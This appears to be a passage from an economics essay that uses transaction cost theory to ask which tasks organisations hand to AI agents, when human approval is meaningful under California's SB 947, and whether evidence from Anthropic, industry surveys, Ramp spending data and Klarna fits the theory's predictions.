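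California's law is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

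The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is mostly about discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must receive written notice with the name or contact details of a person to ask about the decision, and can request a description of the data the system used about them. Once the authorities show that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. The law also bars employers from using an automated system to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer a worker's legally protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against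 them for it. The penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can order more.

Newsom signed other limits on AI at about the same time. One stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reported. Another stops lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). In all of these cases, an agent may still do much of the work.

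### Does a signature give anyone control?

A common objection to these laws is that the person who approves a decision may have no real say in it. She takes the blame when the system is wrong, and the organisation can claim that a human was in charge.

Suppose a large warehouse uses software that recommends 90 warnings and dismissals a week. A proper review takes half an hour, so reviewing them all would take 45 hours, but the manager has only three hours a week. If she reviews six properly and approves the rest unread, and 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she can expect to catch 0.3 of the roughly 4.5 wrong ones each week and approve the other 4.2.

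The approver can even make matters worse if the warehouse's managers drop other checks because they think she is catching the mistakes. California's law doesn't specify how long a review must take or what training the reviewer needs, and it lets her corroborate a recommendation with the same data that the system used. If the time clock recorded a worker as absent when he was in the building, a reviewer who checks the same data will find the same error.

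But an approver with a duty to check has more power than one who merely signs, because if she refuses, the employer can't lawfully use the recommendation. The person who lost his job also has someone to ask, who may discover that the time clock was faulty. And because the employer has to prove that a review took place, it has a reason to keep evidence that a person looked at the case. These protections don't help much if she would lose her own job for refusing.

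Whether an employer provides a real review also depends on what it costs to skip one. If half an hour of the manager's time costs $30, a $500 penalty makes the review worthwhile when the chance of being caught skipping it is above 6 per cent, before counting legal fees and any other damages. If the chance is lower, an employer that considers only the money, and not the harm to a wrongly dismissed worker, would skip the review.

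American procurement rules seem a better guide than California's to what makes approval real. They require agencies to have enough staff with the right expertise, and to keep work in-house if time pressure would leave officials unable to judge it. For the warehouse, this would mean either finding the 45 hours or using the software for fewer decisions. The warehouse could also have the software summarise attendance and let the manager decide whom to warn. That might take it outside the strictest part of California's law, but the statute doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on a system, and the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that the courts will have to settle the question.

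## Which tasks does the theory say to hand over?

Most office work doesn't depend on probity the way diplomacy does, and no law reserves it for people. For such work, transaction cost economics suggests comparing the full cost of delegating a task to an AI agent, including arranging and checking the work, with the full cost of having a person do it. The formulas below illustrate that comparison with invented numbers. They extend Williamson's theory, which he built to explain dealings between people, to AI agents.

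cost of delegating = A + F/N + V + q × d × H + q × (1 − d) × L

cost of doing it by hand = H + h × L

A is the cost of running the agent once. F is the cost of setting it up, and N is the number of times the organisation uses that set-up before it has to redo it. V is the verification cost. The agent fails with probability q, and the check catches a share d of its failures. When the check catches a failure, a person redoes the task at cost H. When it misses one, somebody suffers a loss of L. Having a person do the task from the start also costs H, and that person makes an uncaught mistake with probability h.

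The theory's predictors all affect these costs. Specialised work raises F, because somebody has to write down what only this organisation knows. Uncertainty raises q, and it lowers N if a change in the work makes the old set-up useless. Work that is hard to measure raises V, or lowers d because the check misses more errors. Frequent work raises N.

Huang and colleagues' model has nearly the same parts, but in it the worker chooses how carefully to check, and the person who redoes a failed task can make mistakes. Leaving out those mistakes makes delegation look about 5p cheaper in the first example below and £20 cheaper in the second, which isn't enough to change either result.

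### An invoice and a contract

Suppose a factory has to match each supplier's invoice with an order and a delivery note. A clerk's time costs £20 per invoice, she gets 2 per cent wrong, and each uncaught error costs £50. An agent costs £2,000 to set up and £1 per invoice to run, and the factory uses the set-up for 1,000 invoices. The agent gets 5 per cent wrong, but a check costing £2 per invoice catches nine errors in ten.

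The factory also occasionally reviews a contract with a new pension provider. A lawyer charges £500 and misses a serious problem 2 per cent of the time. Each miss costs the factory and its workers a combined £20,000. The agent costs £5 to run, plus a £20 share of the set-up cost. Checking its work costs £400, because the checker has to read most of the contract herself. The agent gets 10 per cent of contracts wrong, and the check catches half of these failures.

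| Cost per task | Routine invoice | Pension contract |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | £1.00 | £5 |
| Share of set-up | £2.00 | £20 |
| Checking | £2.00 | £400 |
| Redoing caught failures | £0.90 | £25 |
| Loss from uncaught failures | £0.25 | £1,000 |
| **Total with the agent** | **£6.15** | **£1,450** |
| **Total by hand** | **£21.00** | **£900** |

The factory should hand over the invoices and keep the contract with the lawyer. A cheaper agent wouldn't change the decision about the contract, because the contract review would still cost £1,445 even if the agent were free to run. The running cost is often small already. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks and found that people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. Those models are now old, and the figures leave out any human checking.

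*Work Agents* (2026) similarly argues that whether agents are worth using depends partly on the effort users spend describing, checking and revising the work. It cites a finding that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment before an organisation can rely on them. A manager who compares agents only by price and accuracy therefore overlooks some of the effort they require.

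For the contract, improving the check would save more than improving the agent. If the agent made half as many mistakes, delegating would cost £937.50, still more than the lawyer. If the check caught 90 per cent of failures instead of 50, delegating would cost £670, and the factory should hand the task over. Delegating costs the same as the lawyer when the check catches about 78 per cent of failures.

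This fits the argument in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) that whether machines take over a task depends on whether the work can be measured, not on whether it is routine.

d is also the number a manager is least likely to know. Caldwell and Wisdom, in *Five Questions to Ask Before Building an AI Agent*, describe a prototype agent from the British innovation charity Nesta that helped heat pump installers deal with electricity network operators. Users often approved its actions without careful review, especially when the system looked highly automated. If the factory expects its check to catch 90 per cent of failures but it catches only 50 per cent, each review costs £1,450 instead of the expected £670.

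### How many repetitions pay for the set-up

If the factory handled only ten invoices, the set-up alone would cost £200 per invoice, so the clerk should keep the work. The agent becomes cheaper overall at 119 invoices. If the suppliers changed their paperwork so often that the factory had to repeat the set-up every 100 invoices, delegating would cost £24.15 per invoice and the clerk would again be cheaper, even though the agent made no more mistakes than before.

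Arranging a contract can also cost more than a small task is worth when agents hire each other. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market where AI agents trade work, each decision about a contract uses computing power, however little the contract is worth. A contract for one task couldn't cover the cost of arranging it, so the experimenters had agents trade similar tasks in batches of ten. The batch size depends on the prices the experimenters chose.

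The more often a task recurs, the stronger the case for delegating it to an agent, mainly because the set-up cost is spread over more uses. Frequency has a less clear effect on the choice between making and buying in Williamson's theory, because the hope of repeat business also gives suppliers a reason to behave well, which an agent doesn't have.

A small factory can still benefit if a vendor spreads the set-up cost over many customers. If 200 factories with ten invoices each share the £2,000, the set-up adds only £1 per invoice, and delegating costs £5.15 plus the vendor's margin. This works because invoice matching is much the same everywhere, whereas a vendor can't spread the cost of learning one factory's bonus scheme over other customers.

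### Published lists of task features

Researchers and managers have also drawn up lists of features that make a task suitable for an agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, name eleven: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Four of these help most in comparing the list with transaction cost economics:

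- Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to validate the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs expensive human oversight or a highly trusted agent. This is measurement difficulty under another name.
- Reversibility is how far somebody can undo the effects. An agent can redraft an email but can't unsend one. In the formula, reversible work has a lower L.
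- Contextuality is how much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive it is. Like asset specificity, it raises the cost of set-up. It also exposes more private data, which Williamson's predictors don't cover.
- Subjectivity is how far success is a matter of taste. An invoice either matches the order or it doesn't, but somebody who wants a compelling logo has to look at several attempts and say which is better.

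The list leaves out frequency, although the formula shows that frequency alone can decide whether to hand over a task. Williamson's three main predictors leave out whether a mistake can be undone, which matters more with AI agents than with human suppliers. A firm can often sue a human supplier for a loss or settle it in the next contract, but an agent can't compensate anyone.

Tomašev and colleagues also draw on transaction cost economics. They expect routine tasks to be easy to monitor, but they expect monitoring an AI agent on high-consequence tasks to be so expensive that using a person may be cheaper, as in the pension contract.

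In other lists, a single condition is enough to rule out an agent. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), written for software teams, rules one out if a fixed workflow already does the job, if nobody can verify the outcome, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Points in the agent's favour don't override these conditions, though the team may still use a simpler AI system.

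A veto on high-stakes work can forbid delegation that a cost comparison favours. With the better check, the formula favours delegating the pension contract, so the veto wastes £230 a review. But if the factory delegates and the check is the poor one, it loses £550. The factory should therefore delegate only if it is more than about 70 per cent sure that the check is the good one. A veto makes sense for an organisation that has never measured its checks.

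Arun, in *The autonomy dial*, sorts individual actions by how serious an error would be and how easily someone could reverse it. Actions with small, reversible consequences are best suited to an agent working alone, while those with large, irreversible consequences need a person's authorisation. Large but reversible consequences allow some autonomy if the organisation limits its exposure and can detect and undo errors. Judging each action separately is useful because one workflow can contain several kinds. For example, an agent can match an invoice while a person approves an unusually large payment.

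### Do agents pay only in the middle?

Liebau (2026), in *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?*, argues that agents are worth using only for tasks that are neither very small nor made up of parts that depend heavily on one another. The article, published in the Business Times, summarises a working paper that Liebau, who runs an advisory firm in Singapore, presented at a conference in June. He considers agents that buy things, which incur costs for computing, verification and settling each payment. If a task is very small, the settlement fee can exceed the task's value.

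*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, shows how small these tasks can be. The median payment in its production data was $0.007, so a $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. Running the fraud detector on the test payments cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18. The detector broke even at a median payment of about 5 cents. These figures show that checking every tiny payment is wasteful, but they don't show that delegating such payments is wasteful. People can instead investigate an agent once there is enough evidence against it.

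Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "complexity floor", below which negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result can cost more than the task is worth. They would carry out short, predictable tasks of little importance directly, without these steps.

Liebau's upper limit comes from checking. An agent can book a flight, a train and a hotel correctly and still produce a useless trip because the flight lands after the last train leaves, so the checker has to consider how the bookings fit together. Five bookings form 10 pairs that could clash, or 26 combinations counting groups of three or more. Ten bookings form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations.

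Those numbers are a worst case. Someone who sorts the ten bookings by time can find most clashes in nine comparisons, by checking each booking against the next. Programmers run a whole program to see whether its parts work together. So the upper limit probably depends less on how many parts a task has than on whether someone can easily test the whole.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a formula that supports this. When AI carries out a chain of steps and a person deals only with the last one, the expected cost is

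cost of the person's work on the last step ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × ...)

Suppose a chain has ten steps, the AI succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, and the person needs 10 minutes for each attempt, whether the AI is attempting one step or the whole chain. Delegating the whole chain takes the person about 17 minutes, while delegating each step separately takes about 105. At a success rate of 70 per cent, the whole chain takes 354 minutes and separate steps take 143. Delegating long jobs therefore takes much less of the person's time as agents become more reliable, provided the person can tell at the end whether the chain worked.

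Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automatic test. If the pieces depend on one another, as with the trip, somebody still has to check the whole. Liebau likewise suggests keeping the pieces small and independent.

He adds that AI companies sell their services at a loss, so the band will shrink when prices rise. He cites as evidence a report that OpenAI is heading for losses of around $14 billion this year. But a company can lose money because it spends heavily on developing new models, even if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Some tasks would also stay in the band after a large price rise. If both running the agent and checking its work cost five times as much, each invoice would cost £18.15, still less than the clerk costs.

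An organisation can also check only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model of this, which it presents as conceptual and doesn't estimate from data:

cost per action = r × (1 − a) + k × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, and k is the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The β term increases the harm from each unreviewed action as a grows, because later actions build on earlier errors. For example, an agent that records the wrong start date for a worker will use it again in every later payslip.

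Suppose a review costs £1, an unreviewed action does 30p of harm, and β is 1.5. The cheapest policy leaves about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed and costs 73p an action, compared with £1 for reviewing everything and 75p for reviewing nothing. Reviewing the other 22 per cent therefore saves only about 2p an action, and an organisation might reasonably drop those reviews if its errors spread more slowly than it thinks. If an unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs, reviewing everything is the cheapest policy in the model.

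### When somebody else bears the loss

Delegating the pension contract was too expensive because the comparison counted the whole £20,000 loss. Suppose instead that the factory would bear only £1,000 of it, and the workers would lose the rest from their pensions with no way to claim it back. Delegating would then cost the factory £500 a review and using the lawyer would cost £520, so the factory would delegate. It would save £20 a review, while its workers' expected loss would rise from £380 to £950.

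Nobody in this example is careless or dishonest. The factory has compared its costs correctly, and transaction cost economics would predict its choice. But the task isn't safe to hand over, because the expected harm from uncaught failures is greater than it would be with a lawyer. If an agent's mistakes and a person's are equally harmful, L cancels out and the condition for safety is

q × (1 − d) ≤ h

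For the invoices, 0.5 per cent of the agent's results are wrong and get past the check, against 2 per cent of the clerk's, so the task is safe to hand over. For the pension contract, the figures are 5 per cent for the agent and 2 per cent for the clerk, so it is not safe to hand over. Halving the agent's mistakes lowers its figure only to 2.5 per cent, but the better check lowers it to 1 per cent, which is safe.

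A task can also fail this condition when the factory bears every loss itself. If the check on invoices caught only half the errors, expected harm would rise from £1 to £1.25 an invoice, but delegating would still save over £14. Few people would object to the extra 25p if the factory paid it, but they might if its suppliers did.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that agent providers often disclaim responsibility for losses from an agent's mistakes, leaving users uncompensated. They propose insurance, and consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

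If the factory owed its workers the full £20,000, an insurer charging only the expected loss would charge £1,000 for each review by the agent and £400 for each review by the lawyer, and the factory would keep the lawyer. Without that liability, the factory has little reason to buy the insurance.

Making the factory liable for only part of the loss may be enough to change its decision. In this example it keeps the lawyer as long as it bears more than about £1,667, or 8 per cent of the loss. But a factory that bears only 10 per cent would still spend too little on checking the work it does delegate, which would add to the unchecked use of agents that Catalini and colleagues predict.

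### Who should run the agent and who should check it

The comparison so far decides whether an agent does the work, while the choice of governance mode depends mostly on asset specificity. Standard work can go to a vendor, but a task that relies heavily on local knowledge favours an agent that the organisation directs itself, using its own instructions and tests. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly predicts that agents will make markets cheaper and firms smaller, but unevenly, because governance requirements and the cost of moving a firm's official records keep some work in-house.

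*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that checking AI output belongs in-house because it is specialised, uncertain and frequent. Its examples include a doctor who notices a wrong drug dose and a lawyer who recognises an invented citation. Those skills require expertise, but they are not specific in Williamson's sense, since a doctor can use them at any hospital. A factory can hire an outside pension lawyer to check a contract. It would have more trouble hiring an outsider who knows that "standard bonus" means something different in the paint shop, so checks that depend on such knowledge should stay in-house.

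A factory that relies on a vendor's agent for consequential work should want a long-term contract that gives it access to the logs, since the vendor may hold the evidence that Hydari and Muzaffar say the factory needs. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) uses "hybrid" more loosely, for any activity that combines direct control over some parts with buying others, including AI-assisted software development. By that definition, nearly every use of an agent bought from a vendor is a hybrid.

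Farrag wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet applied transaction cost economics to governing AI systems that write code. The predictions below are inferences from the theory and the examples above. Where the organisation's interest differs from what is safe, the table shows what the organisation is likely to do.

| Type of task | Predicted choice | Governance mode | Safe to hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|
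| Frequent, standard and easy to check, such as matching invoices | Agent | Market: a vendor's standard contract | Usually |
| Frequent and easy to check, but full of local knowledge, such as payroll with an unusual bonus scheme | Agent, using instructions and tests the organisation owns | Hierarchy for the work, market for the model | Usually, if someone updates the tests when the scheme changes |
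| Frequent and easy to check, but hard to undo, such as sending the bank file | Agent prepares it and a person releases it | Hierarchy | Only the preparation |
| Frequent, and hard to check without general expertise, such as drafting legal letters | Agent drafts and an outside professional checks | Hybrid: a long contract with access to logs and shared liability | If the check catches enough errors |
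| Rare for one organisation but common elsewhere, such as translating a manual | Agent | Market | If the buyer can judge the result |
| Rare, unusual and easy to check, such as planning one office move | Person | Hierarchy | Often, but the set-up costs too much |
| Rare and hard to check, with a large loss that the organisation bears | Person, perhaps using an agent's notes | Hybrid with an outside professional, or hierarchy if it needs local knowledge | No, unless the check improves |
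| Many interdependent parts and no cheap test of the whole, such as moving a factory to a four-day week | People, with agents on separate pieces | Hierarchy | Only the separate pieces |
| Hard to check, with a large loss that falls mostly on outsiders | Agent, unless law or liability prevents it | Market or hierarchy, whichever is cheaper | No |

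## Are organisations delegating as the theory predicts?

Organisations have mostly given AI agents work that is easy to check and undo, which fits the table of predictions. The evidence on the theory's other predictors is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite of what the theory predicts. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see what its customers' agents do, which outsiders can't, but it also earns money when people delegate to them.

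### Work that is easy to check and easy to undo

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides the largest count of what agents do. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents take through its public interface, and had Claude classify them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, while customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few per cent at most. Anthropic also estimated that 0.8 per cent of the agents' actions are irreversible.

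Measurement difficulty explains this well, because a programmer can run a program and its tests within minutes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in real use and found that such quick checks were rare outside coding. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment, and the team learns of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient has to wait.

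Anthropic's count exaggerates software's dominance because it sampled actions rather than jobs. Suppose one agent takes 200 actions to repair a program and another takes 4 to answer a customer. Software then makes up half of the jobs but 98 per cent of the actions. For privacy reasons, Anthropic also couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, so the figures rely on Claude's judgement of what each action was for.

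In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but said they could fully delegate only between 0 and 20 per cent of it, according to Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*. They often chose tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. The first two reasons match the theory, but the third isn't part of it. Williamson's account of the firm leaves out which jobs staff enjoy, while workers who choose what to delegate will take that into account.

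That share is now out of date. The developers studied by He and colleagues gradually left far more of their coding to AI, though people still reviewed most of the changes.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents and found that 52 per cent of the agents in use mainly served the organisation's own employees. Several teams said they started inside the company because mistakes there do less harm and someone is nearby to catch them. Some agents could only read data and write reports for an engineer. Agents that dealt with customers often had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and wait for approval at the critical ones.

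The table also predicts that organisations will delegate work that is hard to check when outsiders bear most of the loss. Nothing in Pan and colleagues' interviews shows this. But a team that had done so might not know it, or would have little reason to volunteer for an interview, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the prediction is right.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

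Pan and colleagues ran their study from April to November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and analysed the 86 that described agents in production or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Research prototypes took many more steps.

Keeping runs short makes sense when mistakes add up. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without an error about 60 per cent of the time, and thirty steps about 21 per cent. The teams gave similar reasons for keeping runs short, including the difficulty of the problems and the agents' unpredictable planning. Of the 20 agents in the interviews, 16 followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. The only one free to explore did so in an isolated test environment.

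People also helped evaluate the output of 74 per cent of the agents, and another AI model judged the output of 52 per cent. All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge combined it with human review. In two of those teams, the judge sent cases it was unsure about to an expert, who also checked a random sample of the cases it was confident about.

These percentages are rough because respondents could skip questions. Only 60 answered the one about steps and 31 the one about checking, so sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way for the first and 15 for the second. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks. Some of the researchers work for IBM or the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and companies that sell AI, including Google and Amazon, supported the research with gifts. Those sponsors would probably have preferred to hear that agents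 need less supervision, which makes the main finding a little more credible.

In Anthropic's count of tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent of calls for the most complex, compared with 73 per cent overall. If uncertainty and difficult checking kept work under human control, as the theory predicts, people should have been involved more often in the complex tasks. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who approve less but interrupt more. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer reviews the finished work later.

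Both explanations describe a change in the kind of control. Hamamoto's *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (2026) reports a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 coding sessions, in which people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division of decisions resembles the employment contract Coase described.

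In its June Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how many of the decisions people left to the AI, on a scale of 1 to 5. The lowest ratings went to calculations and translations, where the request largely determines the answer. The highest went to apps, websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices that nobody specified. So people do delegate work with incomplete instructions, at least when they can look at the result and ask for another version.

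The evidence therefore doesn't clearly support uncertainty as a predictor. Uncertainty also predicted poorly in the tests on human outsourcing, and for agents it seems to matter less than whether somebody can judge the outcome. The prediction that people will keep tasks with many interdependent parts for themselves has slightly better support. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 per cent of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but only 16 per cent used them for processes that ran across several teams. The report is close to marketing, but Anthropic sells agents and has no obvious reason to understate the second figure.

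### A company that delegates as much as it can

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an organisation delegates heavily. By August 2026, Anthropic's employees were directing six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. Even outside the technical departments, reading everything their agents produced would have taken employees half the working week.

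Human attention had become the main limit on how fast sessions finished. Agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, an agent that worked twice as fast would shorten a 100-minute session only to 90 minutes, while a person who answered twice as fast would shorten it to 60. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

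The company's figures for output per person don't follow the order the theory suggests, but they don't show whether the prediction is right. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the number of contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, while invoices per employee in accounts payable rose only 1.4 times. Invoices are easier to check, so accounts payable should have gained more from agents. But older software may already have handled most of the routine invoices, and accounts staff can't process more invoices than suppliers send. Processing a contract with an agent's help is also not the same as handing it over to the agent.

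Anthropic is also an unusual case. It makes the agents, its staff are skilled at using them, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The company was preparing to go public when it published the study.

### What only one firm knows

Asset specificity had the most support in tests on human work. For agents, it predicts that jobs that depend on local knowledge will stay with people until someone writes that knowledge down.

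Anthropic's June report linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents most often named judgement and an understanding of context as things AI would never be able to do. This agrees with the theory, but some of that judgement is general expertise, which a worker could take to another employer. The respondents were also regular Claude users, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

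Interviews with companies provide better evidence of the hazard itself. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American firms that use Claude. Building a good automated workflow requires experts, who were reluctant to build their own replacements. One interviewee compared it to digging your own grave, according to *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. When expert reviewers at another firm resisted an automated approval process meant to double their output, the firm's leaders considered giving them gift cards, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*.

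The risk that a payroll clerk will withhold information from her written instructions is more than theoretical, and a gift card probably wouldn't change her mind.

The choice of governance mode fits the predictions too. Of the 20 agents Pan and colleagues studied closely, 17 ran on a commercial model from an outside supplier, and 17 used software the team had written itself instead of a ready-made framework. One reason the teams gave was that a general product couldn't connect to their own systems and data. This is close to the table's prediction for work that depends on local knowledge, which is hierarchy for the work and the market for the model. However, some of these teams belong to firms that sell agents, so the final user didn't always write the software.

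Pan and colleagues also found signs of dependence on one model. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement because switching entirely would have broken its agent. Most teams, though, had adapted to this risk in advance by not retraining models for their own use, partly because they would have to repeat the expense with each new version.

### How often a task recurs

The prediction about frequency is hard to test because hardly anyone publishes how often one organisation repeats one task. Anthropic's reports show only how concentrated use is across all its customers. In the January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of use on Claude.ai, its chat service, and that use by business customers who connect their own software to Claude had become more concentrated. Anthropic (2026) found that by February, use of the chat service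 had spread over more tasks.

Set-up effort could explain this difference, because connecting software is worthwhile only for frequent tasks, while typing a question takes almost no work. But a task can be common across thousands of customers and rare for each of them, so the figures can't confirm this explanation.

Falling set-up costs may also make frequency less important. One of Anthropic's sales representatives built a customised dashboard with AI in three to four hours. In the 2025 staff survey, employees said that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done, including nice-to-have dashboards. Transaction cost economics is of little help in explaining such work, because it compares ways of getting a job done and assumes the job will be done.

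### Does work that firms already bought go first?

A firm that has outsourced a job has usually already described it to an outsider, agreed a price and found a way to judge the result. If the theory is right about why firms outsource work, these jobs should be among the easiest to give to an agent.

Nine of the 58 firms Anthropic interviewed had cut back on contractors, including software developers, customer service staff, lawyers and administrative workers. The firms had already outsourced most of that work, often to another country. One financial company stopped using well over a hundred foreign contractors who had processed data or written software. Only two firms said that an employee had lost their position because automation had eliminated the job entirely.

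That seems to support the prediction, but contractors are also cheaper and less painful to drop than employees, so firms that ended contracts for that reason alone would show the same pattern. About two-thirds of the firms said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, so the largest effect was on in-house jobs that were never filled. Nobody reported how many of the 58 firms had contractors to cut. If only 20 did, nearly half of those 20 cut back.

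The sample is also unrepresentative. It included only Anthropic's customers and, as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out, left out firms that had tried Claude and given it up.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Ryan Stevens, an economist at the American expense management company Ramp, follows the spending of Ramp's customers from 2021 to 2025. Stevens ranked firms by the share of their budget that went to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, before ChatGPT appeared. The quarter of firms that had relied most on freelancers then spent less on them, and the share of their spending that went to AI companies rose by 0.8 percentage points more than it did in the quarter that had relied on freelancers least. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelancers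 was associated with about 3 cents more spent on AI.

This is the strongest evidence that outsourced work went early, because Stevens compared what firms paid rather than asking them why. But the 3 cents leaves out most of the cost of delegation. Suppose a firm replaces a $500 freelance job with $15 of AI use, and an employee paid $60 an hour spends two hours on instructions and checks. The job then costs $135, so the firm saves 73 per cent, not 97. Some firms may also have dropped the work or hired an employee to do it, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms.

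If firms are replacing freelancers with agents, the agents should be able to do freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests this with 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Agents received the same briefs and files, and people judged whether a client would accept the result as a substitute for the freelancer's. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Developers have released far stronger agents since, so that score is a baseline and a poor guide to what agents can do now.

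Spending on freelancers was already falling when agents failed almost all of the projects in the index. Both findings can be true if firms weren't handing whole projects to agents. An employee using an AI model can write the product description or tidy the spreadsheet that she would once have sent to a freelancer, and judge the result herself. The index also leans towards long, complicated jobs with many files, while the freelance jobs that disappeared were probably shorter.

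On this reading, AI has moved some work back inside the firm, as in the payroll example, where an agent lowers the cost of doing the work in-house. In Anthropic's June survey, 27 per cent of users said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Interviewees at the 58 firms also described 100 internal tools they had built with AI. Twenty of these tools replaced a product the firm used to buy, and the other 80 automated work that people had done by hand.

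### Klarna hires people again

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents and had cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two. Most of Klarna's customer service staff had worked for outside companies, so this too was work that Klarna was already buying rather than doing itself.

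In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, which had lowered quality. Klarna kept its AI assistant, so only part of the work went back to people.

The explanation fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, since Klarna could count chats, minutes and salaries from the first day but could not measure quality as easily. But the evidence is one executive's account, and Klarna was preparing to list its shares at the time, which gave it a reason to reassure customers and investors.

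Some reversals have causes other than poor quality. Later in 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts it had linked to a new AI voice system for phone calls. The bank apologised and admitted it hadn't properly considered everything relevant when it decided it no longer needed the jobs. The staff's union said calls had been rising, not falling. If so, the bank had misjudged how much work was left for people to do, and better checks on the system's answers wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

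### Other explanations for the same pattern

Agents may simply do the work they are good at, as in the capabilities account of the firm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still having large gaps when it has to choose goals. This difference in ability would also produce the split in which people plan and the AI executes.

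Model capability can't fully explain how much people delegate to AI. In conversations that all used Claude Sonnet, people left more decisions to the AI in Anthropic's coding tool than in its chat and office products. The median blog post took one instruction in the coding tool and 13 rounds of conversation in the other products. The requests were similar, so the difference probably came from how each product arranges the work or from who chooses to use it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude mostly to automate tasks. Its head of economics said the researchers didn't know whether better models or greater willingness to delegate was responsible, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases a Report That Confirms AI Is 'Displacing Workers'*.

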